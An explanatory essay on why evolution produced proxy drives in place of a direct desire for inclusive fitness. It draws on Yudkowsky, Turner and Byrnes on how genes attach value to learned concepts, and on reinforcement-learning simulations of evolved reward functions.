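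Yudkowsky's claim is reasonable for the pure reproducer, which has no drives to fall back on. Ignorance would do less damage to someone who had all the usual drives and also wanted to spread his genes, because he would still have friends and still avoid rotten meat. But the extra goal would do little for him, and it would hurt him whenever a mistaken theory led him to override a sound drive.

Genes might have supplied the knowledge along with the goal, as in the design with inborn strategies described earlier. Yudkowsky accepts that this is possible in principle but again replies that selection cannot redesign a whole mind at once. He compares the proposal to asking why evolution didn't give people a ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, and leave them to design their own biochemistry.

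This explains why evolution did not replace every drive with explicit knowledge, but it does not rule out a few inborn beliefs. Yet people are not even born knowing that sex leads to babies, a simple fact that has been true throughout human existence. Perhaps this knowledge would have added little, since sexual desire already led people to have babies.

### Desires come first

The drives for food and sex existed long before planning or any idea of a descendant, so a goal built on that idea could help only where those drives were not enough.

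Each person also develops desires long before she could learn the concept of inclusive fitness. A newborn wants milk and warmth. A four-year-old wants sweets, friends and perhaps a career as a firefighter. She may learn where babies come from at six and what a gene is at fifteen, but she will probably never hear of inclusive fitness. If she does, she will judge it by what she already cares about. Yudkowsky imagines that people would typically respond by asking where the fun would be.

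People come to value some things they learn about late, such as a religion or a football club, but often because these offer approval, company or something else they already want. A community could teach its children that spreading their genes is the most important thing in life, and some of them might sincerely believe it. But the next generation could drop the belief if the teaching stopped.

An evolved desire can also appear late. Sexual attraction develops years after birth and is often directed at men or at women, whom a baby cannot yet tell apart as kinds of people. The need to learn the concept of fitness first therefore makes a direct fitness goal less likely but does not rule it out. Much depends on whether genes can make the brain value a concept it has learned.

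### The grandchildren objection

A commenter on the essay about the missing knob raises the strong objection that early humans could count their surviving grandchildren and compare the number with their neighbours', without needing Darwin or Mendel. That count follows inclusive fitness far more closely than a taste for sugar does. Suppose one woman bears eight children, loses six, and ends up with four grandchildren, while her neighbour bears five, raises four, and ends up with twelve. Selection favours whatever the neighbour did, despite her fewer births, and so would anyone counting grandchildren. A grandmother could even roughly account for other relatives by counting each of her full sister's grandchildren as half of one of her own, the ratio Hamilton's weights give.

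The commenter also says that many animals seem able to count grandchildren. That is doubtful, at least for gorillas, which leave their families when they reach breeding age, so a grandmother may never meet her grandchildren. The claim is much stronger for humans.

Yet grandchildren do not dominate most people's plans. The commenter feels slightly better imagining two grandchildren than none, but worse imagining a hundred, and says that a desire to read books influences an ordinary day more than any thought of descendants. Comfort, curiosity, competition and status nearly always matter more. The commenter argues that replacing all these motives with the single goal of having more grandchildren would raise the same person's fitness today, and probably would have in ancestral conditions too. If a missing concept had been the main obstacle to a direct fitness goal, people should at least have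 evolved to plan their lives around grandchildren, whom they could see and count.

One person's introspection is weak evidence, and some people have clearly wanted many descendants. In Genesis, God rewards Abraham by promising him descendants as numerous as the stars, which suggests that he wanted them. But the objection requires only that this desire rarely overrides others, which seems true of most people.

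The essay's author first replies that a grandchild count is still a proxy, and that evolution has given people some desire for surviving grandchildren. This does not explain why the desire is so weak. When the commenter presses the point, the author lists four conditions that selection would have needed in order to make humans value fitness directly:

- people sometimes wanted it and used that desire in making plans
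- they carried out the plans
- the plans worked, so that the planners did not, for example, overthink things and die
- genetic differences could make people more or less inclined to do all of this

Nobody in ancestral times made plans to increase their inclusive fitness, so selection had no such planning to build on. The author suggests that people may have wanted grandchildren, but either did not act on plans to have them or made plans that did not work. The author concedes that this makes the theory consistent with the evidence, but not necessarily a better explanation than other theories.

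This concession weakens the argument considerably. Whatever kept the desire for grandchildren weak would probably have kept a desire for genetic fitness weak too, even among people who understood Hamilton's rule. The missing concept would still have been an obstacle, but supplying it would have made little difference.

Nobody has established what the other obstacle was. The commenter suggests that planning for grandchildren may have taken more thought than it was worth, that people may not have been intelligent enough to plan that far ahead, that evolution may have been limited to adapting older drives, or that few genetic changes could have adjusted this desire. These explanations predict different outcomes for ancestors who did plan for grandchildren, but no family records go back far enough to check. If planning took too much thought or was too difficult, these ancestors should have ended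 up with no more grandchildren than their neighbours. If genes could not easily adjust the desire, they could have ended up with many more, but their descendants would not have inherited the inclination to plan.

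## How genes could attach value to a learned concept

Suppose an ancestral woman had worked out the idea of inclusive fitness. For selection to make her descendants want it, a mutation would have had to connect the idea to their reward circuitry. But a child receives her genes at conception, years before she could learn the idea, and she might store it in different neurons than her mother did. The mutation would therefore have had to attach reward to a pattern of brain activity that did not exist yet and had no fixed location.

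In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that genes mostly cannot attach value to a learned concept. His main example is death. He thinks genes cannot build a circuit that frightens a person when, and only when, she thinks about death. If he is right, a direct fitness goal would have been hard to evolve even in a species that understood fitness.

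### Turner's argument

In Turner's example, programmers want an AI system to value trees. They plan to train a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting a very large number of internal connections, and they expect it to learn roughly the concept of a tree that people have. Before training, they want to write a rule that rewards the network according to how many trees it represents as existing. They can't, because they don't know which connections will end up representing trees, or in what form. Turner thinks genes are in the same position with respect to the brain.

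The comparison works best if a newborn's brain resembles an untrained network. Turner assumes that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, probably holds most of what a person knows about the world and probably *learns from scratch*, meaning that its connections start out more or less random. He notes that even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person, so two people are unlikely to represent death in the same neurons. He says his conclusion could still hold if the cortex did not learn from scratch.

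Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, defends a similar assumption. In *Two subsystems* (last revised in January 2026), he estimates that more than 90 per cent of the brain learns from scratch, including the cortex, the cerebellum and the amygdala. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that brain-imaging studies find genetic influences on the structure of the whole cortex. Byrnes sees no conflict, because genes can determine which areas connect to which, and so what kinds of pattern each area tends to learn, without supplying the patterns. Similarly, an image-recognition network has a carefully designed layout before training, but it can't recognise a cat until it has been trained.

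Genes can't specify every connection in the brain separately because the genome holds too little information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each carrying two bits, or 6 billion bits. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so even at one bit per connection, a full list would need roughly 17,000 times as much information as the genome contains. Genes therefore have to work through general rules of growth and learning. This doesn't prove that experience supplies the rest of the information, since a few growth rules applied repeatedly can produce a very large number of connections.

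Unlike learned concepts, signals from the eye arrive along nerve cells in predictable positions, so genes could connect those cells to a circuit that responds to cute faces and releases reward. Turner does not object to such circuits. The taste for sugar works in much the same way, because the tongue has sugar sensors before the child knows what food is.

He thinks genes have no such access to thoughts about one's family, about cheating on a partner, or about somebody's higher status. Yet people react strongly to all of these. Turner concludes that one of three things must be true:

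- genes can find learned concepts in the brain, by a method that AI developers could also use
- genes can find them, but only by a method that AI developers could not copy
- genes cannot directly pick out most of the thoughts that interest us, and people come to care about such things by a less direct route

Turner believes the last. He does not deny that genes influence what people love and fear. His claim is about how they do it.

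### People born blind

Learned concepts might have more predictable locations than Turner supposes. Perhaps every child learns to recognise edges, then shapes, then people, and the brain stores each in a consistent position relative to the one before. Genes could then wire reward to the place where the concept of a person usually forms.

Turner replies that people born blind develop very different functional areas in the brain, so their concept of a person probably forms somewhere else. A circuit wired to the usual place would miss it. If that circuit were an important reason people care about each other, people born blind should care less about others, and they don't.

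One commenter was unconvinced because neuroscientists know so little about how the brain's layout relates to its concepts. The argument also rules out only circuits that find a concept by its position. Turner accepts that evolution might have found another kind of circuit, but he initially put the chance below 4 per cent. He raised his estimate to 8 per cent after talking to another AI researcher, Richard Ngo, and then lowered it to 3 per cent.

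The last change came partly from an old dispute about whether pecking in chicks is innate. Konrad Lorenz had said it was. Daniel Lehrman replied that Zing-Yang Kuo had traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg, and that calling a behaviour innate does not explain how it develops. His reply is a good reason to use the word carefully, but it only weakly supports lowering the estimate, because conditions inside one egg are much like those inside another. Genes can therefore rely on them almost as safely as on the position of the eye.

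### What newborns respond to

Both Turner and his critics rely on inborn detectors, and there is good experimental evidence for some of them. In 1975 Carolyn Goren and two colleagues tested 40 newborns, with a median age of nine minutes, who had not yet seen a real face. The researchers slowly moved four patterns across each baby's view: a simple drawing of a face, two versions with the features scrambled, and a blank. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow the face than to follow any other pattern.

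Many psychologists doubted this result. Mark Johnson and colleagues repeated the experiment in two maternity hospitals and reported in 1991 that they had found the same preference in the first hour of life. They also used a different method to follow the preference over the first five months, and found that it declined during the second month. A plausible explanation is that a crude inborn detector directs the baby's attention towards faces until the cortex has learned to recognise them.

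Johnson had also studied chicks with Gabriel Horn in the 1980s. Chicks raised in darkness preferred to approach a stuffed junglefowl, the wild ancestor of the domestic hen, over an artificial object. But the chicks did not prefer an intact bird to one the researchers had cut up and rearranged, as long as the rearranged bird still had a recognisable head and neck.

These detectors are useful but very simple. A chick that accepts a jumbled hen is not recognising its mother, and a baby who follows a drawing does not yet have the concept of a person. The detectors can explain how someone comes to love her sister, or to worry about her while she is away, only if they influence what the brain learns later.

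### Byrnes's account of how reward reaches a concept

Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, and Turner's essay builds on his work. Byrnes describes everything a person has learned as a huge set of unlabelled entries. One entry might represent that a friend has just insulted her. Activating that entry has to make her angry, but no gene could specify in advance which entry it would be.

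His proposed solution, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), divides the brain into the parts that learn from scratch and a smaller "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify the steering subsystem's circuits in more detail. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an article in Asterisk magazine, praises this synthesis. Its author had suggested in 2016 that evolution built many specialised signals for training different parts of the cortex.

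Byrnes illustrates the process with the fear of spiders:

1. An inborn detector in the brainstem responds to small things that skitter, and it makes the person jump. It responds to harmless centipedes too, and it misses a venomous spider that sits still.
2. Another part of the brain, probably in or near the amygdala, receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict the jolt. Whenever it predicts wrongly, the error changes its connections. It gradually comes to rely on whichever cortical signals go along with spiders, wherever they happen to be.
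3. The prediction can then set off the jolt by itself. Someone who hears that there is a spider behind her feels it without seeing anything.

Because the genes supply a detector and a learning rule that finds the concept of a spider, they don't have to specify where the brain will store it.

The predictor could easily learn the wrong association. A woman who is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears might become afraid of Taylor Swift. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem prevents this by forcing her attention onto the spider, which ends the daydream, and by letting the predictor learn only while she is attending to what she sees.

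He thinks social feelings begin in the same way. Inborn detectors for faces, voices, touch and smell all switch on one signal that roughly means another human is present. A predictor learns to switch on the same signal when the person merely thinks about someone. This would also explain why blind people care about others, since voices and touch could train the predictor wherever the concept of a person had formed.

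Byrnes's next step is more speculative. He suggests that when the signal comes on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own bodily sensations. The steering subsystem can then treat any feeling the cortex represents at that moment as the other person's. He uses this to explain compassion towards people we like, spite towards people we hate, and a desire for other people's admiration. *Social drives 1* (2025) develops one of dozens of inborn drives, a "sympathy reward". The May 2026 version of his main paper still presents the whole account as a sketch.

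Byrnes considers the detectors and predictors "rock-solid", but he is less sure of the later steps and considers his accounts of particular social instincts oversimplified at best. He has not identified the neurons that carry the shared signal, although he suggests looking for them by tracing where the face detector sends its output. His account still shows that genes could attach feelings to a learned concept without specifying where the brain stores it. This works only if a detector can respond to what the concept represents often enough to train the predictor.

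### Could genes identify a concept by examples?

A commenter on Turner's essay suggested a different method, in which a few examples or rough conditions single out a concept without defining it. If genes encoded a handful of pictures of trees, some process could activate the pictures once the brain had developed and attach reward to whichever neurons responded most strongly. The commenter did not think genes store literal pictures. For death, the conditions might be that it follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves others unable to do anything.

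Turner agreed that this is possible in principle, but said that many such schemes sound plausible and then fail when somebody tries them. He also pointed out that the suggested conditions are often learned concepts themselves. For example, before genes could use "serious illness" to identify the concept of death, they would need a way to identify the concept of serious illness.

His collaborator Quintin Pope added that cultures have very different ideas of death, and that children often have to be told it is bad and not just a long sleep. If genes had tied fear to the concept, children should become afraid as soon as they acquired it. The commenter answered that the important features of the concept hardly vary. For example, people everywhere agree that a dead lion can't kill you. This is a fair reply to the point about cultural differences, but it doesn't explain why children would need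 to be told that death is bad.

### Older circuits and bodily signals

Jacob Cannell, another commenter, argues that evolution has solved this problem many times. In what he calls proxy matching, a simple inborn circuit roughly identifies a target during a critical period, and a learned circuit then takes over. A chick at first follows any large moving thing nearby, which is nearly always its mother, and later follows only her. If it sees a person or a glider instead during the critical period, it may follow that permanently.

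Cannell extends this to sexual attraction, even though it appears years after birth. Inborn circuits could respond to body shape and other visible signs, and the brain could then attach its learned concepts of men and women to that response. He points out that people can also find pictures attractive, as one would expect if the circuits respond to appearances. Pope similarly argues that sexual desire arrives late mainly because reward circuitry changes as a person matures.

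Turner replies that imprinting relies on things an animal can see or hear, which he had always said genes could use. He asked what simple cue could reliably pick out the thought that someone is cheating you. Cannell himself calls his method only "reasonably" reliable, and only in a normal childhood. Both men think genes supply crude cues and learning builds on them, but Cannell counts this as genes locating a concept and Turner doesn't.

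A later review of Turner's essay makes a stronger criticism. Long before the cortex existed, animals had circuits that regulated hunger, fear and mating. According to the reviewer, evolution connected the newer parts of the brain to these circuits through signals from inside the body. The cortex learns partly by predicting those signals, which connects much of what it learns to the older drives from the start. Just thinking about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon can set off the body's old fear response.

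Turner conceded that he should have discussed this, but asked whether anybody knew that it gives genes access to abstract concepts. The armed man example doesn't settle this, because Byrnes's predictors would produce the same reaction. *Mammalian Brains Seen through the Lens of Evolution* (2026) supports the reviewer's general picture. It argues that evolution elaborated older circuits instead of replacing them, and that the cortex still controls behaviour through them. But this evidence is about how the cortex produces actions, and doesn't explain how a bodily signal could pick out an idea that has no particular effect on the body.

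### Does selection need to locate the concept at all?

Geoffrey Miller thinks Turner's whole approach misunderstands evolution. Some gene variants build slightly different brains, he argues, and the variants whose brains work better spread. This doesn't require genes to have access to the finished brain, any more than to a finished spine. If it did, genes could not have produced hearts or retinas either. He calls the doubt about an inborn fear of death a failure of imagination.

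Turner replied that he agreed about selection, and that people plainly evolved to avoid death in many situations. His claim is about what a mutation can do to a developing brain, and Pope compared it to using chemistry to work out what a cell can and cannot do. Turner imagined frogs that learn to recognise a dangerous undercurrent which gives no sign that an inborn detector could use. Selection would favour frogs that feared the undercurrent, but there might be no mutation that produced that fear. Biologists would probably never notice the missing fear, because they would be studying the dangers that frogs did evolve to avoid.

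Selection needs only variants that work, as Miller says, but those variants first have to arise. The comparison with a spine is misleading on this point because a spine develops in the same place in every embryo, next to the same tissues, while a concept depends on what a person happens to learn. Another commenter observed that babies are born with a blink reflex but not with a fear of dying.

Miller's other evidence is that people's values are partly heritable. A 2015 analysis of twin studies by Tinca Polderman and colleagues covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. It found an average heritability of 0.49, meaning that genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation between people. Miller says that political, religious and moral values are moderately heritable too, and that growing up in the same family often makes surprisingly little difference to them.

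These figures did not trouble Pope, who had guessed about 50 per cent. Heritability does not show how genes produce variation in a trait. Genes build feet, but the number of feet a person has is barely heritable, because most people who lack a foot lost it through accident or illness. Conversely, a gene variant that made babies' faces more delightful could make the desire for children heritable without acting on the concept of a child.

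Miller also points out that the heritability of many traits rises with age, which Byrnes would expect. Byrnes says he likes a certain chocolate, the Charles River and thousands of other things, and that there can't be a gene for each. Instead, genes affect his senses of taste and beauty, and over the years he discovers what suits those senses. Someone with an unusual set of inborn rewards may need decades to find a way of life, or a political party, that satisfies them.

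A gene variant that changed only how people thought about one abstract thing, such as power, would be better evidence for Miller's view. A commenter proposed this test but admitted that it would be difficult to show that the variant had no other effects.

### Looking for a cue to fitness

All the workable methods need a cue that accompanies the target and that a simple circuit can detect. Sweet food contains sugar, and a face has dark patches in roughly the right places. Inclusive fitness has no look, sound or smell, and it depends partly on what would have happened without the organism's help.

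Signals from inside the body don't help much either. Orgasm, pregnancy and nursing all produce them, but a predictor that learned from these signals would attach value to sex and babies rather than to inclusive fitness. When a woman's help enables her sister in another village to raise a third child, the woman's inclusive fitness rises by the equivalent of half a child of her own, but her body produces no signal of the gain.

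Identifying fitness by examples could also attach value to the wrong concept. Suppose the examples were nursing a newborn, feeding a nephew and watching one's grandchildren play. In a brain without the concept of fitness, the neurons that responded most strongly would represent something like "the children of my family", and that concept would receive the reward. Even a woman who had both concepts would probably come to value the children, because the examples fit both and she would think about the children far more often.

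### Family, death and fitness

The obstacle is weakest for family. Relatives have faces, voices and smells, and they are usually around during childhood. A commenter suggested that genes could make a child grow attached to the face she sees most often in her early years. This would also attach her to adoptive parents, as in fact happens. Turner accepts that genes can do this, though he doubts that they find the concept of family in the process. For selection the difference hardly matters, as long as people love and feed the right children often enough. (How humans recognise their kin is a separate subject.)

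The obstacle may be real but have little effect in the case of death. Detectors for pain, heights and sudden loud noises protect people from many dangers before they understand any of them. Once people can plan, they can see that dying would prevent nearly everything they want. Pope says he would hate to have his arm turned into a balloon animal. Evolution gave him no special aversion to that, but he can work out the consequences.

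Planning does not lead people to value fitness in the same way. A woman has reason to avoid death because it would take her from her friends and children. But if she learns that contraception has lowered her inclusive fitness, she may have lost nothing she cares about, so her other desires give her no reason to value fitness. Genes could not attach value to fitness through a detector either. Turner's argument therefore applies more strongly to inclusive fitness than to the other two, even if his critics are right about nearly everything else.

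The argument may also explain part of the puzzle about grandchildren. A grandmother's inborn detectors can respond to the baby in her arms, and her brain can learn to love that child in particular, but the detectors cannot respond to the difference between having four grandchildren and having twelve. Genes could still have made her want more grandchildren by increasing the pleasure she takes in babies, though this would only have strengthened a proxy for fitness.

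## Why reproduction is a poor signal to learn from

An animal whose only reward came from reproducing would learn very little from it, though such a reward could work in principle. Suppose a woman's brain gave her a burst of pleasure whenever one of her children was born or reached adulthood. Reward makes an animal more likely to repeat whatever it did just before, so she could learn by trial and error how to have more children, even without a concept of fitness. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a 2010 paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, calls this a fitness-based reward, because the total an animal receives over its life equals its fitness. In the paper's example, the birth of a child earns one unit of reward and nothing else earns any.

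### Late, rare and mixed with luck

A child is born about nine months after conception and takes well over a decade to grow up. By then the mother has eaten thousands of meals and made countless other choices, some of which helped the child survive. If she felt a burst of pleasure when the child reached adulthood, it would mostly reinforce whatever she had just done. Computer scientists call this the credit-assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which earlier actions contributed to a result.

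Births are also rare, and they start too late. A four-year-old has to decide what to put in her mouth more than ten years before she could have a child. Someone who dies from eating a poisonous mushroom cannot learn from the mistake.

Learners can sometimes cope with a long delay between an action and its result. A chess program can learn from wins and losses alone, even if the decisive move came fifty moves before the end, because it plays millions of games and learns which positions tend to lead to wins. A person has only one life to learn from, and luck strongly affects how many of their children survive. A careful mother may lose three children to a fever while a careless neighbour raises six.

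### How many lives it would take

Suppose people who dry their meat raise an average of 2.02 children to adulthood, and people who don't dry it raise 2.00, a difference of 1 per cent. The calculation below uses these invented averages to show how many lives somebody would have to observe to notice the difference.

It assumes that lives are independent of each other and that the number of children varies as a Poisson count, the pattern that results when events happen independently at a constant average rate. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. The observer accepts a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference, in either direction, where none exists, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The number of lives needed in each group is then

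(1.96 + 0.84)² × (2.02 + 2.00) / 0.02² ≈ 79,000.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 follow from the two error rates. A community of 500 people would have to keep accurate records for more than 300 generations, or about 8,000 years. It would need even longer if family sizes varied more than a Poisson distribution predicts.

The observer would need about 820 lives in each group to detect a 10 per cent advantage, but bigger effects are easier to detect. About 40 lives in each group would reveal a practice that raised the average from two children to three. Even 40 lives is far more evidence than one person could get from her own children.

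A person who didn't need so much certainty could choose between two customs by copying whoever had more children. If she compared one person who dried meat with one who didn't, and tossed a coin when they tied, she would pick the better custom only about 50.4 per cent of the time.

Learning about food is much easier. Suppose one patch of bushes has ripe fruit on 80 per cent of visits and another on 40 per cent. By the same standard of proof, an animal needs about 20 visits to each patch to learn which is better, and it can make those in a few weeks.

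Glukhov (2022) similarly argues in *Reward is not enough* that entrepreneurs and criminals may not get enough attempts in a lifetime to separate skill from luck, and that people in such situations have to rely on rules of thumb, norms and habits. Customs can preserve what earlier generations noticed about reproduction, for example that a certain plant kills babies. An animal can also learn from a single obvious disaster. A bird that loses all its eggs to a crow could nest elsewhere next year, though it would be responding to the empty nest and not to its lifetime number of offspring.

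Natural selection can make use of a 1 per cent difference that no individual could detect. Suppose a gene variant causes the difference, each copy of it raises its carrier's reproduction by 1 per cent, and the population has 10,000 people, who carry 20,000 copies of each gene. If chance fluctuations are ignored, the variant goes from a single copy to nearly everyone in about

(2 / 0.01) × ln(20,000) ≈ 2,000 generations.

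By Haldane's formula, chance still eliminates about 98 per cent of new copies of a variant that raises reproduction by 1 per cent, so a single life is as poor a guide for selection as it is for a person. But about 20 million lives contribute to the result over the 2,000 generations a successful variant takes to spread to everyone. No separate record is needed, because the number of copies in the population reflects all the earlier gains and losses. A variant that lowered reproduction by 1 per cent would have practically no chance of spreading to everyone.

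### How an inborn reward passes on the result

A gene that shapes a reward signal can give each individual the benefit of many earlier lives. The signal has to come soon enough after the behaviour for the brain to strengthen the right action. The behaviour it encourages must also have been associated with more surviving offspring over many generations. Sweetness meets both conditions. A girl tastes a fruit within a second of biting it, so she can learn in one afternoon which trees are worth climbing.

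Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, describe this as a division of labour. Inborn rewards reflect what stays the same from one lifetime to the next, such as the fact that ripe fruit is nourishing. The organism learns what varies, such as where the fruit grows this year. A place or sound that predicts fruit can become rewarding, but this learned reward still depends on the inborn one.

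According to Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reproduction is not a primary reinforcer, which means it is not rewarding from birth as food and water are. They note that even an appetite for salt uses several signals, from the tongue, from swallowing and digestion, and from detectors that monitor the blood. The tongue responds long before the blood changes, so an animal can learn from the taste without waiting to find out whether the salt was beneficial.

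Some theories of motivation derive reward from the body's needs. Water, for instance, is rewarding because it reduces a deficit. But Hamidi and Deacon (2026) point out in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that these theories still rely on evolution to explain why the body regulates its water to one level rather than another.

### Searching for the best reward

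Computer simulations can test whether an animal leaves more offspring when its rewards differ from fitness. They usually use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The experimenter chooses the reward and measures the agent's fitness separately.

David Ackley and Michael Littman combined evolution and learning in an early simulation published in 1991. Singh and colleagues explain that the simulation directly evolved secondary rewards, which an animal would normally have to learn. In their own 2009 study, they searched for the best primary rewards. For each candidate, they simulated many lifetimes in varying environments and calculated the average fitness. The best reward was the one with the highest average, whether or not it had any obvious connection with fitness.

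In one experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 time steps in a 6 × 6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Their locations changed from one lifetime to the next. The agent's fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry, and a meal relieved its hunger for just one step. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, which assigned different values depending on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty.

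Many of these reward functions produced more fitness than any fitness-based reward did. The best gave the agent −0.05 when it was both hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, and much larger positive rewards when it was not hungry. Drinking therefore improved the agent's reward slightly at once, while it was still on the far side of the grid from the food. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst. A penalty of 0.04 worked best, and agents rewarded too much for not being thirsty spent so much time avoiding thirst that they ate too little.

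Another experiment put food inside two boxes. The agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the prey escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did during that time could raise its fitness. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent a slightly better reward whenever a box was half open. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and could eat efficiently as soon as food appeared. Agents with a fitness-based reward did not start learning that boxes contained food until step 10,000.

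Singh and colleagues report that agents with the best reward ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. Those with a fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box until it closed again. This took ten steps on average, longer than an efficient trip to the other box. Agents with some other rewards opened boxes even more often but did not stop to eat.

These results partly follow from how the researchers set up the comparison. The candidate rewards included the fitness-based ones, so the best candidate could not do worse than those. The researchers also designed worlds in which, before it could eat, the agent had to do something that did not itself raise fitness. But the simulations also helped fitness-based rewards, because fitness depended on food and an agent could eat hundreds or thousands of times in its life. An animal rewarded only for births would have far less to learn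 from, so it would probably be at a greater disadvantage.

### Why limits matter

A *bounded agent* has limited knowledge, lifespan, memory or computing power. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that these limits are why a reward separate from the designer's goal can help. In their simulations, a designer wants a bird to eat as many worms as possible, and can either reward it only for eating worms or add other rewards.

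The bird lives in a small grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The added reward encourages it to take actions it has not taken recently from the same place, so that it keeps searching.

In the first experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The added reward helped at intermediate planning depths, sometimes as much as planning two steps further. It made no difference to a bird that could plan eight steps ahead, because that was enough to reach a worm from anywhere in the grid.

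In the second experiment, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but could see a worm only when it was on the same square. It also could not remember which places it had already searched. The results, averaged over 200 runs of 200,000 steps, were:

| Bird | Worms eaten per step | Average steps per worm |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Rewarded only for worms | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
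| Rewarded for worms and for varying its actions | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Keeps track of where it has searched | 0.1153 | 9 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms ate fewer than two in a typical run, far fewer than a bird moving at random. A likely reason is that it kept returning to where it had found its first worm. The next worm was always somewhere else, and no worm could appear in the old place until the bird had eaten the one elsewhere. The best reward gave varying actions nearly seven times as much weight as eating worms, and with it the bird ate worms at about 65 per cent of the rate of the bird with a memory.

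Two further experiments gave the bird a mistaken model of part of its world. In one, it could not tell apart two squares in a dark room. When rewarded only for worms, it went in and out on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. With the best reward, which discouraged it from visiting places where it predicted badly, the bird took the long way round and ate more than six times as many worms. A reward tuned in one of these worlds also worked well in the other.

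Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from having rewards that differ from the designer's goal. The case for indirect rewards therefore depends on how limited the animal is. (A mind that already knew the consequences of its actions could plan without learning everything by trial and error.)

An agent with several drives may also do better if it keeps them separate. Hamidi and Deacon cite work by Dulberg and colleagues (2022 and 2023) in which agents made up of several competing "selves" outperformed agents with a single combined reward in complex, changing environments. This supports keeping drives separate, but it isn't a direct comparison between drives and a reward for fitness.

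### What newer simulations add

The experiments of 2009 and 2010 used tiny worlds and mostly simple learning methods. Since then, researchers have evolved rewards for several Atari games, according to the survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Researchers remain interested partly because, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, nature does not define a reward function, so evolution must have produced some kind of inner preferences. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method in which evolution also sets how much each reward counts at different stages of training. The agent receives one of these rewards whenever its action visibly changes something.

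Inborn rewards would be more useful if they also helped with problems that ancestors had not faced. Metoyer (2026) tested this in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* with agents that had to find keys and open doors. Each agent had four needs, which it could satisfy by seeing something new, picking up an object, putting one down, or opening or closing something. An evolutionary search used two tasks to adjust how much each need mattered, how far an event satisfied it and how quickly it returned.

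Metoyer then trained new agents on a third task that had not been used in the search. Agents with the selected drives succeeded 46 per cent of the time, averaged over the whole of training. Agents rewarded only for completing the task averaged 0.4 per cent, and those that also received a reward for novelty averaged 6 per cent. The drives were therefore useful beyond the tasks that had shaped them, though this was only one new task. A hand-designed reward that specified which key and door events mattered did better, reaching 77 per cent.

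The same drives failed badly when Metoyer added an action that instantly satisfied every need. Average success on one of the original tasks fell from 83 to 14 per cent, below the 29 per cent that agents with no added drives had managed. The search had never included such a shortcut, so it could not have favoured drives that resisted it. The taste for sugar shows that natural selection has the same limitation.

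### Rewarding agents for inclusive fitness

Agents can learn from a direct reward for inclusive fitness if somebody supplies it in a convenient form. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave each of 64 agents a different set of six genes, with two possible variants of each gene. The agents repeatedly played a game called the prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the other player a benefit *b*. After each game, an agent received

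its own payoff + *h* × the other player's payoff,

where *h* was the fraction of genes at which the two agents matched.

The agents could recognise one another but could not see each other's genes. They still learned to cooperate with agents similar enough to themselves, and the threshold matched Hamilton's rule, with *h* in place of relatedness. When the researchers removed the second part of the reward, no agent cooperated.

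The reward already contained the rule, which makes the match less surprising. Cooperating changed an agent's reward by *hb* − *c*, which is positive exactly when *hb* > *c*. The measure of similarity also differs from Hamilton's. Two agents chosen at random matched at half their genes on average, so they counted as half related, whereas random members of a population have an average relatedness of zero on Hamilton's measure.

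The experiment shows that learners can pursue inclusive fitness without separate drives for food or company, but the designers had to remove nearly everything that makes reproduction hard to learn from. They assigned the genes, calculated the similarity of every pair and decided how much fitness each outcome was worth. They also delivered the reward immediately after each game, and the agents didn't need to consider any later consequences of their choices. Luck hardly affected the result of an action, and the agents could play each opponent many times.

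An earlier study, *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), also replaced the slow evolution of rewards with a reward designed to match fitness. Rosseau and colleagues report that its agents learned to survive and reproduce in a world where the population could grow and shrink. At every time step, each agent's reward was the number of agents alive, weighted by their genetic similarity to it. Rosseau and colleagues propose testing a similar reward, and another that adds points for births and subtracts points for deaths, on agents that forage, fight and have offspring in a larger simulated world. They have not yet run that experiment.

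A computer can calculate rewards based on inclusive fitness because it has a complete list of who is alive and which genes they carry. No animal has such a list, and even a woman who heard about a nephew's birth could not tell from the news which of her past actions had helped.

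## When several desires serve reproduction better than one

A mind that can predict the results of its actions can learn what to do before it has children. With complete knowledge, it would not need drives, as Yudkowsky concedes with his example of a pure reproducer, who eats and explores only because she knows that both help her reproduce. By the same reasoning, she would look after a niece because she knew how closely they were related. She could also explore as selectively as curious humans do, if she knew which kinds of inquiry had helped her ancestors.

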